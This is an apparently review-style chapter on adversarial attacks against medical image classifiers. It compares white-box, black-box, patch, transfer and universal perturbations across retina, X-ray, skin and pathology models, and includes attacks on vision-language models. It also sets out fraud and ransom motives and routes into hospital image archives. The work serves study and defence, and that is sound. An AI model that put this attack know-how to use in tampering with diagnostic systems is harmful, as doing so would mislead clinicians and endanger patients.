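Suppose an X-ray's "no finding" logit is 3.18 above its "pneumothorax" logit, and the gradient of the difference has an L1 norm of 810. The boundary is then 0.0039 away. If a third class, "mass", has a logit 2.4 below that of "no finding", with the same gradient norm, its boundary is only 0.0030 away, so an untargeted attack needs a smaller change than it did with two classes. The third class doesn't help an attacker who specifically wants "pneumothorax", and may force a larger change, because the image must now also avoid being labelled "mass".

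If everything else stays the same, adding a class either brings the nearest boundary closer to an image or leaves it at the same distance. In practice, adding a class requires retraining the network, which also moves the existing boundaries.

### Three diagnoses under attack

Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers for three diagnoses, each modelled on a well-known published system:

- diabetic retinopathy, or damage to the retina caused by diabetes, at a grade that calls for referral
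- pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays
- melanoma, a skin cancer, on magnified photographs of moles

Each task had its own fine-tuned ResNet-50. The PGD attack took 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. The black-box version computed the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same design, then used them against the first.

They also tested adversarial patches, visible stickers that an attacker can add to any picture. They trained each patch on the whole training set with random positions, rotations and sizes, using a version of expectation over transformation. As a control, they pasted ordinary patches of the same size, cut from the pictures the classifier had most confidently assigned to the target class.

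The table shows accuracy, then AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher disease score than a random healthy one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
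| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.4%, 0.000 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.5. The attack reversed the order by pushing each diseased image towards "healthy" and each healthy image towards "diseased". Anyone who knew that all the images had been attacked could swap the two answers and be right every time. That wouldn't help a hospital where only a few images had been altered, because swapping would also reverse the diagnoses for all the others.

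Accuracy and AUROC can diverge because accuracy depends on a threshold, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. On X-rays with ordinary patches, accuracy was 92.1% but AUROC was close to chance. That can happen if most of the test images are healthy and the classifier calls nearly everything healthy.

The black-box attack on skin photographs must also have worked much better on one class than on the other. When a diseased and a healthy image are both labelled correctly, the diseased image has the higher score. If 37.9% of the images in each class had still been labelled correctly after the attack, the diseased image would have scored higher in at least 14% of the pairs, but the AUROC of 0.071 means it did so in only about 7%.

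In the control, covering part of the picture did some damage by itself, especially to the skin classifier, whose accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Adversarial patches did far more damage. On skin photographs, black-box patches reduced accuracy to 1.4%, compared with 37.9% for black-box PGD perturbations.

After the white-box PGD attack, the classifiers were wrong with an average confidence of 100.0%, compared with 90% to 96% on clean images, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack. But the budget of 0.02 is two and a half times that of the guacamole attack, and we can't tell from an accuracy of zero at that budget how close the boundary was. The black-box attacker also had the advantage of knowing which network design to copy.

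### Smaller budgets and more diagnoses

Ma and colleagues repeated the white-box attacks on the same three diagnoses with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table gives accuracy at 1/255. The attack in the last row takes PGD-style steps but optimizes the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

| Attack, budget 1/255 | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
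| Single sign step | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative, 40 steps | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Logit-gap attack, 20 steps | 0.04% | 0% | 0.2% |

A single step was nearly enough to fool the retina and X-ray classifiers, which is expected if the log-odds are close to linear over so short a distance. But the X-ray classifier was a poor diagnostic tool even on clean images. Its AUROC was only 0.61, so much of its 94.0% accuracy probably came from the large number of healthy images.

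The researchers then added diagnoses to the X-ray task. The three-class version has "no finding", "pneumothorax" and "mass", and the four-class version adds "nodule". Under the stronger attacks, a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy to zero on all three versions, so the differences between them show up only at 0.3/255.

| Attack, budget 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
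| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| Single sign step | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Logit-gap attack | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The single-step results are the most informative, because the other attacks left hardly any correct answers to compare. After a single step, accuracy was about 17% of its clean value with two classes, 11% with three and 4% with four. Clean accuracy also fell as classes were added, but not by enough to explain this pattern. The logit-gap attack breaks the pattern at three classes, but the differences under the strong attacks are so small that this exception matters little.

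*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports a similar comparison with ResNet-18, a smaller network. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy on retinal photographs from 71.3% to 12.8% with two classes and from 50.0% to 6.7% with four. On skin photographs, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 36.9% with two classes and from 60.0% to 8.5% with three. Both results fit the geometric explanation that each added class gives an untargeted attacker another boundary to cross.

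A budget of 0.3/255 is useful for measuring how close the boundary is, but rounding removes a change that small when the image is saved as an ordinary file. The size of the budgets is also uncertain, because Ma and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1. If they measured the budgets on that scale, each is half as large on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Whether medical models are easier to attack

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones. Their attacks on medical images generally succeeded with perturbations smaller than 1/255, while they say that targeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images often need more than 8/255. But their own attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, including the only one available in a two-class task. A targeted attack on ImageNet is harder because it has to produce one particular label out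 of 999 wrong ones.

The figure of 8/255 is also too high as a general requirement. The guacamole attack was targeted and succeeded at 2/255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and succeeded on every one. The average L∞ change needed was 0.004 (about 1/255) for any wrong label, 0.006 (about 1.5/255) for a typical target and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) for the least likely label. Some images needed more than these averages, whereas Ma and colleagues looked for a budget at which more than 99% of attacks succeed. Even so, most of the apparent eightfold gap disappears once both attacks are untargeted.

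ResNet-50 allows a closer comparison because Ma and colleagues used the same design. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) tested the ordinary ImageNet version with a new attack that starts at a distant picture with the wrong label and follows the decision boundary towards the original. With a budget of 0.0006, about a seventh of a step in an image file, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 51.0% for PGD. The targeted version, with a budget of 0.002, about half a step, also reduced accuracy to 37.0%.

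The belief that medical models are unusually fragile has nevertheless persisted. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review article, repeats it and cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and below 8% on MRI scans after changes of 0.004. These accuracies are low, but they don't support a comparison with ImageNet models, as the table shows. For every attack in the table, any wrong label counts as a success.

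| Classifier | Source | Budget, in steps of 1/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Brendel and colleagues | 0.15 | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* | 0.26 | 7.8% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | Ma and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Retina, ResNet-18 | *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* | 1 | 12.8% |
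| Skin, ResNet-18 | *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* | 1 | 36.9% |
| CT scans | *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* | 1 | 25.6% |
| Mammograms | *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* | 1 | 23.9% |

Four of the five medical classifiers kept more accuracy at a full step than MobileNet did at about a quarter of a step. The X-ray classifier is the exception. If its budget is measured on the −1 to 1 scale, it kept 0.6% accuracy at a budget that left the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 37.0%, so it may really have been more fragile.

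The classifiers in the table differ in design, clean accuracy and type of attack, so their vulnerability can't be ranked precisely. But ordinary networks for both medical and natural images can fail when pixel values change by about one step or less, where a step is the smallest change an image file can store. To show that medical models are generally easier to attack, researchers would need to train the same network on medical and natural images, with the same number of classes, and then use the same attack on both.

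### Whether the networks are too large

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the fragility they saw. The first is that medical images can have rich biological textures, which may make the network sensitive to large areas unrelated to the disease. They consider this only a partial explanation, because some natural images have complex textures too. They consider the network's size more important, arguing that a network built to sort a thousand kinds of object is too complex for a simple diagnosis.

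To support this, they plotted the loss around individual images. They moved each image by up to 8/255 along each of two gradients, one from the classifier and one computed on other networks. The loss rose steeply around the medical images but stayed nearly flat around the natural ones. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, medical images also produced simpler patterns than natural images.

Saying that the loss rises steeply near an image is largely another way of saying that small changes fool the network. The steep rise doesn't show that size is the cause, because the researchers never varied the size.

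Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) varied model complexity in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained four ResNets, with 8 to 50 layers, and a plain network with five convolutional layers, all from random weights rather than ImageNet weights. They used two-class tasks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and melanoma on skin photographs, and a four-class task on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Clean accuracies were all between 95% and 97.5%. The table gives the average accuracy under 20-step PGD over ten training runs.

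| Network | Chest X-ray, 1/255 | Skin, 0.1/255 | Retinal scans, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The table exaggerates the typical difference between networks, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budget for each task that gave the largest gap between the most and least robust ones. It therefore supports Ma and colleagues less strongly than it first appears to. Within the ResNet family, the 8-layer network did best on all three tasks, but performance did not decline consistently beyond 20 layers. Accuracy also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 16 percentage points for the ResNets.

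The five-layer network doesn't have a small number of weights, either. Its layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, each 7 pixels square, for a total of about 8.5 million weights. The standard ResNet-20 has only about 0.27 million. If Rodriguez and colleagues used that version, their "least complex" network had about thirty times as many weights as the ResNet-20, which was much easier to fool. The five-layer network also lacked the shortcut connections that carry numbers past some of a ResNet's layers. Any of these differences could explain its robustness, so the experiment is better evidence about depth and design than about the number of weights.

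Larger size doesn't seem to make ImageNet models more fragile. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that larger networks tended to be slightly more robust than smaller ones of the same type, though not for every type, and that size had little correlation with robustness across types. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a clearer trend, with each tenfold increase in weights lowering the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. But that average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, pasted objects and ordinary image damage, so it doesn't show how the networks would fare against PGD.

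Adversarial training changed the ranking of the networks in the medical experiment. On X-rays attacked at 10/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-8 kept 82.1% accuracy and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 61.1%. On retinal scans at 4/255, the ResNet-50 kept 68.0% and the ResNet-8 kept 47.3%. In both cases, the more robust network was also more accurate on clean images. Rodriguez and colleagues advise clinics without the expertise to defend a model to choose the least complex one that performs well enough. That may help a little, but adversarial training seems to help more. The ordinary five-layer network had 88.4% accuracy at 1/255, while the adversarially trained ResNet-8 kept 82.1% under a perturbation ten times as large.

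The medical networks that Mouton and colleagues trained adversarially kept 57% to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. On tissue slides, this training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage from 24.9% to 45.8%.

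## Why an attack built on one medical model works on another

A white-box attack needs the network's weights, which a hospital or company may keep private. An attacker without them can try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and hoping the real model makes the same mistake. Medical classifiers may be especially vulnerable to transfer attacks because developers build many of them from the same few ImageNet networks and public image collections.

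### Boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between different models' decision boundaries. The boundaries were closer to each other than to the images. In one comparison, the boundary of a simple linear model was about 4 units from the images and less than 1 unit from the other models' boundaries. Moving an image 5 units toward the linear model's boundary would typically carry it across all of them.

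*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that similar boundaries can't be the whole explanation. If model A's boundary is close to model B's, the reverse is also true, yet attacks often transfer better from A to B than from B to A. Models with similar boundaries should also give an adversarial example the same wrong label, but often they don't. The paper therefore considers one adversarial example at a time. An example transfers if the original and altered images are on different sides of one of the second model's boundaries. This is true almost by definition, but it shows that transfer depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as the distance between boundaries.

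The effect of direction is easy to calculate if the second model's score is roughly linear near the image. Suppose its boundary is an L2 distance d away by the shortest route, and the surrogate's perturbation points at an angle θ to that route. The image then has to move a distance of

d / cos θ

to cross. If the two models' gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the perturbation transfers at no extra cost. If cos θ is 0.05, the image has to move 20 times as far.

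### Errors transfer more easily than chosen labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive test of transferability on ImageNet. They used five networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For targeted attacks, they chose a label very different in meaning from the true one. They computed perturbations on one network and tried them on the other four, then computed perturbations on four networks together and tried them on the fifth.

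| Surrogate | Second network gives any wrong label | Second network gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four networks together | 94–100% | 11–46% |

The networks shared some mistakes even when the attack did not target a particular label. When two of them mislabelled a picture altered to fool VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time, although 999 wrong labels were possible.

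These perturbations were large. With a single surrogate, the typical change to a pixel value was about 23 steps out of 255, more than ten times the limit in the guacamole attack. Much smaller perturbations fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly to others.

The angle between two models' gradients helps explain why some attacks transfer. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero. But in a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would be about 19 times larger, enough for a large perturbation to transfer but not a small one. Over such large distances, the gradient only approximates how a model responds. As the researchers moved one picture along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 switched between wrong and correct labels several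 times.

In a two-class medical task, the table's two columns would match, because each image has only one wrong label. But we can't assume that errors would transfer as often as they did on ImageNet, where the second network could output any of 999 wrong labels.

In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the same medical images labelled with many classes and with only two. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks of different designs and attacked each one with adversarial images built on the others. They compared PGD and other existing attacks with LatAtk, a new attack that alters only the diseased area. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over the 12 pairings of a source network with a different target network.

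| Task | PGD | LatAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 23.5% | 56.9% |
| Skin, two classes | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Retina, five classes | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| Retina, two classes | 76.2% | 87.4% |

Reducing the number of classes made PGD attacks transfer better on skin photographs but slightly worse on retinal ones, while LatAtk attacks transferred worse on both. Results for individual pairs of models varied far more than these averages. PGD perturbations built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 93.4% of retinal photographs when there were five classes and 55.5% when there were two. The paper also gives the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. These results don't support a general rule that errors transfer more easily, or less easily, with two classes.

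### What the two medical models have in common

Bortsova and colleagues varied what the surrogate and the attacked model shared, one factor at a time. They used three tasks:

- detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, from 88,702 photographs of the retina
- finding 14 kinds of abnormality on 112,120 chest X-rays
- detecting cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, from 327,680 small pictures of tissue

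The eye and lymph node tasks each have two classes. A chest X-ray can have several of the 14 labels at once, so the chest results are averages over the labels.

The researchers trained two network designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, starting from ImageNet weights or random ones. The attacks were untargeted, and the attacker could neither see the attacked model's weights nor submit test images to it. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly more than in the guacamole attack. The researchers judged the changes almost invisible on eye and tissue images and subtle but visible on X-rays. When they randomly rearranged the same pixel changes, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its value on unaltered images, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes and not merely from the added noise.

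The table gives the attacked model's AUROC, averaged over two attacks and both designs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a surrogate of the same design as the attacked model and the second is for a surrogate of a different design. Both models were trained on the same images.

| Attacked model's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
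| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.44, 0.55 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.75 |

On the eye task, two models that had the same design and both started from ImageNet shared almost all their weaknesses. An attack built on one lowered the other's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00, compared with a fall from 0.86 to 0.44 when both started from random weights. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack on retinal photographs, which left almost none correctly labelled, also benefited from models that shared a starting point, design and training set.

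The damage on the eye task came from the similarity between the two models. When a randomly initialized surrogate attacked a model pretrained on ImageNet, AUROC fell only to 0.80, or to 0.86 if their architectures also differed. So ImageNet pretraining didn't make the eye model easy to attack with every surrogate.

The chest results show the same effect on a smaller scale. With the same design, AUROC fell by 0.47 when both models started from ImageNet and by 0.27 when both started from random weights. The lymph node results show the opposite, with falls of 0.26 from ImageNet and 0.46 from random weights. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that starting from ImageNet increased transfer most on the tasks where it most improved diagnosis. It raised clean AUROC by 0.08 on the eye task and 0.03 on the chest task, but did not raise it on the lymph node task. The pattern is plausible but rests on only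 three tasks.

### Why a shared ImageNet start helps the attacker

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already detect edges, textures and more complex patterns. If those patterns are useful for the new task, training may leave many of the weights nearly unchanged. Two hospitals that fine-tune the same network can therefore end up with models that respond to the same details, possibly including the same non-robust features. A perturbation that disrupts one model's response to those details will then disrupt the other's too.

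This can be put in terms of angles. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part that both models share and a part of its own, all at right angles to one another. If the shared part has length a and each model's own part has length b, the cosine between the two gradients is

a² / (a² + b²)

If the shared part is three times as long as each model's own part, the cosine is 0.9, and the surrogate's perturbation has to move the image only 1.1 times the shortest distance. If each model's own part is three times as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.1, and the perturbation has to move the image ten times the shortest distance.

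Bortsova and colleagues suggest two ways that starting from ImageNet weights could bring models' decision boundaries closer together. Models of the same design start from identical weights, and models of any design may keep similar features learned from ImageNet. Identical weights can't be the only cause, because the effect also appeared between Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, which can't share weights. On the eye task, attacks between different designs lowered AUROC to 0.24 when both models started from ImageNet weights and to 0.55 when both started from random weights. The link with diagnostic benefit also supports the retained-features explanation, since training is more likely to preserve features that improve diagnosis. But the researchers inferred this explanation from attack success rates and didn't measure the features or boundaries.

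### What private training data changes

To test the effect of training data, Bortsova and colleagues split each collection in two, with no patient in both halves. They trained the attacked model on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or a random 50% of the other half. All the models started from random weights. The table again gives AUROC, first for a surrogate of the same design as the attacked model, then for one of a different design.

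| Surrogate's training images | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacked model's | 0.44, 0.55 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.71 |
| The other half | 0.56, 0.66 | 0.56, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.74 |
| Half of the other half | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.71 |

Training the surrogate on other patients weakened the attack on all three tasks. The effect was largest on the lymph node task, where AUROC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when the surrogate and target had the same design. Changing only the design weakened the lymph node attack about as much, and changing the data as well added little. On the eye task, design and data mattered about equally.

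The angle argument fits these results. A network learns peculiarities of its own training images as well as signs of the disease, and those peculiarities add to the part of its gradient that other models don't share. They may matter most in directions where the images hardly vary, because ordinary training does little to fix the boundary's position there. The number of images matters too. Halving the surrogate's data weakened the eye attack further, even though neither surrogate had seen any of the attacked model's patients, probably because a surrogate with less data learns less of what the two models would otherwise share.

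Both halves still came from the same collection. An outsider would probably have images from other scanners and other kinds of patients, which should weaken transfer further. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which studies another two-class task, similarly sorts attacks by whether the attacker has the defender's data, network design, both or neither. It notes that real attackers rarely have data from the same distribution as the defender's.

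The researchers also attacked models trained on a tenth of one half of the data, as a small clinic's model might be. They built these attacks using surrogates trained on all of the other half. Both models started from either ImageNet weights or random weights. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack, then under an attack built on a surrogate of the same design, then under one built on a surrogate of a different design.

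| Task | Both start from ImageNet | Both start from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.88, 0.13, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Chest | 0.69, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.63, 0.63 |
| Lymph node | 0.79, 0.73, 0.75 | 0.81, 0.78, 0.79 |

The eye model that started from random weights looks almost immune to the attack, but its clean AUROC of 0.61 made it little use for diagnosis. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the clean AUROC to 0.88 but let an outsider's attack reduce it to 0.13. The lymph node task is better evidence that private data can protect a model, because the model that started from random weights was slightly more accurate than the one that started from ImageNet, and the attack lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03.

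These results also limit Ma and colleagues' claim that medical models are easy to attack, which was based on white-box tests. In Bortsova and colleagues' black-box tests, perturbations generally became visible before they became highly effective.

### One pattern for many images

The perturbations so far were computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. This is possible if the gradients for different images have something in common, so that one pattern pushes the scores for many images toward errors.

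Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on seven network designs, all fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The networks classified skin images into seven kinds of lesion, cross-sectional scans of the retina into four conditions, and chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.3% for skin, 95.8% for the retina and 98.4% for the chest. The patterns' L2 norm was 4% of an average image's for skin and chest and 6% for the retina, and the researchers called them almost imperceptible. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changed.

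| Task | Fooling rate across the seven designs | Random pattern of the same size | Inception v3's pattern on other designs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven classes | 88–95% | 5–17% | about 45% |
| Retinal scans, four classes | 50–73% | 0.2–1.4% | about 2% |
| Chest X-ray, two classes | 49–82% | 2–7% | about 10% |

The fooling rate depends partly on the mix of classes, so the skin classifiers' high rate does not by itself show that they are the most fragile. A pattern that pushed every image into one class would change half the labels in a balanced two-class test and three-quarters in a balanced four-class test. In the skin test, where the rarest class had 39 of 3,015 images, pushing every image into that class would change almost 99% of the labels. Many of the patterns did push most images into one or two classes.

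On X-rays, the two VGG networks had fooling rates of about 50% because they put nearly every altered image in the same class. Inception v3 reached 82%, so the same pattern turned many pneumonia images into "normal" and many normal ones into "pneumonia". A linear classifier could not change labels in both directions, because adding a fixed pattern changes every image's score by the same amount.

When there are two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for any single image, but universal attacks differ. A universal pattern aimed at "normal" should leave the labels of normal images unchanged, while an untargeted one tries to reverse both classes. With a pattern aimed at "normal" and half the size, Inception v3 labelled 96% of X-rays normal, compared with 53% with random noise. An attacker who wanted to hide disease would need only the pattern aimed at "normal".

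The patterns transferred poorly between network designs. The retinal and chest figures in the last column are barely above those for random noise, and targeted patterns did no better than chance on other designs. All seven networks had started from ImageNet and learned from the same medical images, so a shared starting point and shared training data do not guarantee transfer. Hirano and colleagues suggest that patterns may transfer better when the images are in color and there are more classes, which would fit the skin result, but they didn't test this separately.

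An attacker may not need medical images to make a universal pattern. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used natural images to make patterns that fooled medical classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet models, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Keeping patient images private therefore doesn't rule out universal attacks, though whether an attacker needs access to the model is a separate question.

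### Vision transformers and models that write text

Many recent pathology classifiers use a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled tissue images, often from millions of slides. Developers leave its weights fixed and train a small classifier on the features it produces, so one foundation model can support many diagnostic tools. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven such models, most of them vision transformers. They used a universal pattern that disrupts the features without targeting a particular diagnosis.

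The pattern, built on a model called UNI2-h, reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3% on new pictures of nine kinds of colon tissue, close to the 11% expected from guessing. Without any adjustment, it also lowered the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. On pictures from a separate collection, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models.

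The patterns may transfer between these models because the models learned similar features from similar images. A shared ImageNet start can't be the main explanation if they learned their features from pathology slides. Wang and colleagues also found that a pattern fitted more closely to UNI2-h did more damage to that model and less to the others, as expected if it relied on weaknesses the others lacked. Their patterns transferred much better than those of Hirano and colleagues, but the two studies used different images, networks and aims, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

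Transfer between transformers and older networks is harder to judge. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers of five skin conditions. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 27.6% for a vision transformer, from 94.2% to 70.0% for ResNet-50 and from 84.0% to 54.4% for VGG16. The researchers conclude that transformers are more fragile. But they set out to build perturbations on the transformer and test them on the other two networks, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the ResNet-50 and VGG16 results come from that test or from direct attacks. If the perturbations were transferred, only the transformer faced an attack built for it, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is more robust.

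Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Unlike classifiers, they have no fixed list of diagnoses, but they also turn the image into features, so a perturbation built on one system's image reader can affect another's answer. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Background Matters* on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and skin photographs. They used four publicly available image readers as surrogates and altered only the background, outside the diagnostically important area.

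A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores for a wrong but believable diagnosis, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong. With a budget of 16/255, the attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on QwenVL, two open general-purpose models. It scored 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, which are both specialised for medicine, so medical training didn't reliably protect them. It scored about 0.47 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three earlier attacks scored 0.37 to 0.40 on OpenAI's GPT-5.

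Larger perturbations worked better. On QwenVL, the score rose from 0.43 at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.74 at 16/255. The largest limit is eight times that of the guacamole attack, so these results are weaker evidence about barely visible changes.

### What a success rate can hide

Most of these studies sum up transfer in a single success rate. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that this is inadequate because it ignores how large or visible the perturbation was. They tested seven networks on four collections of medical images, using seven attacks and perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Success barely correlated with the size of the perturbation or with how similar the altered image looked to the original. Attacks succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time between different transformers, and 72.0% to 82.4% of the time between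 different convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50.

The success rates that Curl and colleagues reported may also include mistakes that the attack didn't cause. They used networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks, so the networks had never learned the diagnoses. The researchers counted every wrong label after the attack as a success and gave no error rate for clean images. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine classes, so random guessing would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time.

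Pre-existing mistakes would also explain why perturbation size seemed not to matter. When the maximum perturbation grew 16-fold, the success rate of attacks from one convolutional network to another stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. In Bortsova and colleagues' eye task, by contrast, quadrupling the maximum perturbation of a single-step attack lowered AUROC from 0.56 to 0.32. The attacks in the 2026 study had some effect, since they succeeded more often on the networks they were built on, but without an error rate on unaltered images, nobody can tell how much of the 91% is due to transfer.

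The same problem affects the *LatAtk* figures to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues required the surrogate, but not the attacked model, to label the clean image correctly, so their success rates include some of the attacked model's ordinary errors. On the seven-class skin task, the four networks mislabelled 9% to 13% of clean images. A single-step attack between different designs succeeded 15% to 24% of the time, so perhaps half of those successes were mistakes the model would have made anyway.

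## Who could alter a medical image and what could stop it

An attack on a medical classifier requires someone who would gain from a different diagnosis and who can access the image before it is classified. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that the United States has many such people. Insurers there process billions of medical claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and each decision determines who pays.

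### Who gains from a changed diagnosis

The argument starts from existing fraud. Clinics "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. The *Science* article puts total medical fraud at $250 billion. Other practices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject the claim, and to bill for its component diseases, such as hypertension, instead. Each code is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the ones insurers are most likely to accept.

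Once insurers demand images as proof, dishonest clinics have a reason to falsify them. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier calls the photograph malignant. A clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic can perturb the real one instead. The financial motive is real. In their earlier technical paper, Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

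Clinics aren't the only ones with a motive:

- A drug company could perturb the scans taken after treatment, so that software measuring tumors reports that they shrank. One estimate cited in the technical paper puts the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.
- An insurer that has to cover eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy could push mild cases over to "healthy".
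- A criminal could tamper with an unknown number of a hospital's scans and demand a ransom, as Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, suggest. They add that a patient might exaggerate an injury to get treatment sooner.

All these schemes work best when the software's answer has consequences by itself. If a doctor reads every scan and makes the decision, an attacker gains much less by fooling the software.

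### Where the image is exposed

Hospitals usually keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, which connects the scanners, a central archive and the doctors' workstations. Levy and colleagues describe how an intruder could get in through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or physical access to the equipment. An intruder who controls one scanner can alter that machine's images, and one on the network can alter new scans as they pass. With access to the archive, an intruder can alter every scan, and with access to a workstation, the scans its doctor views.

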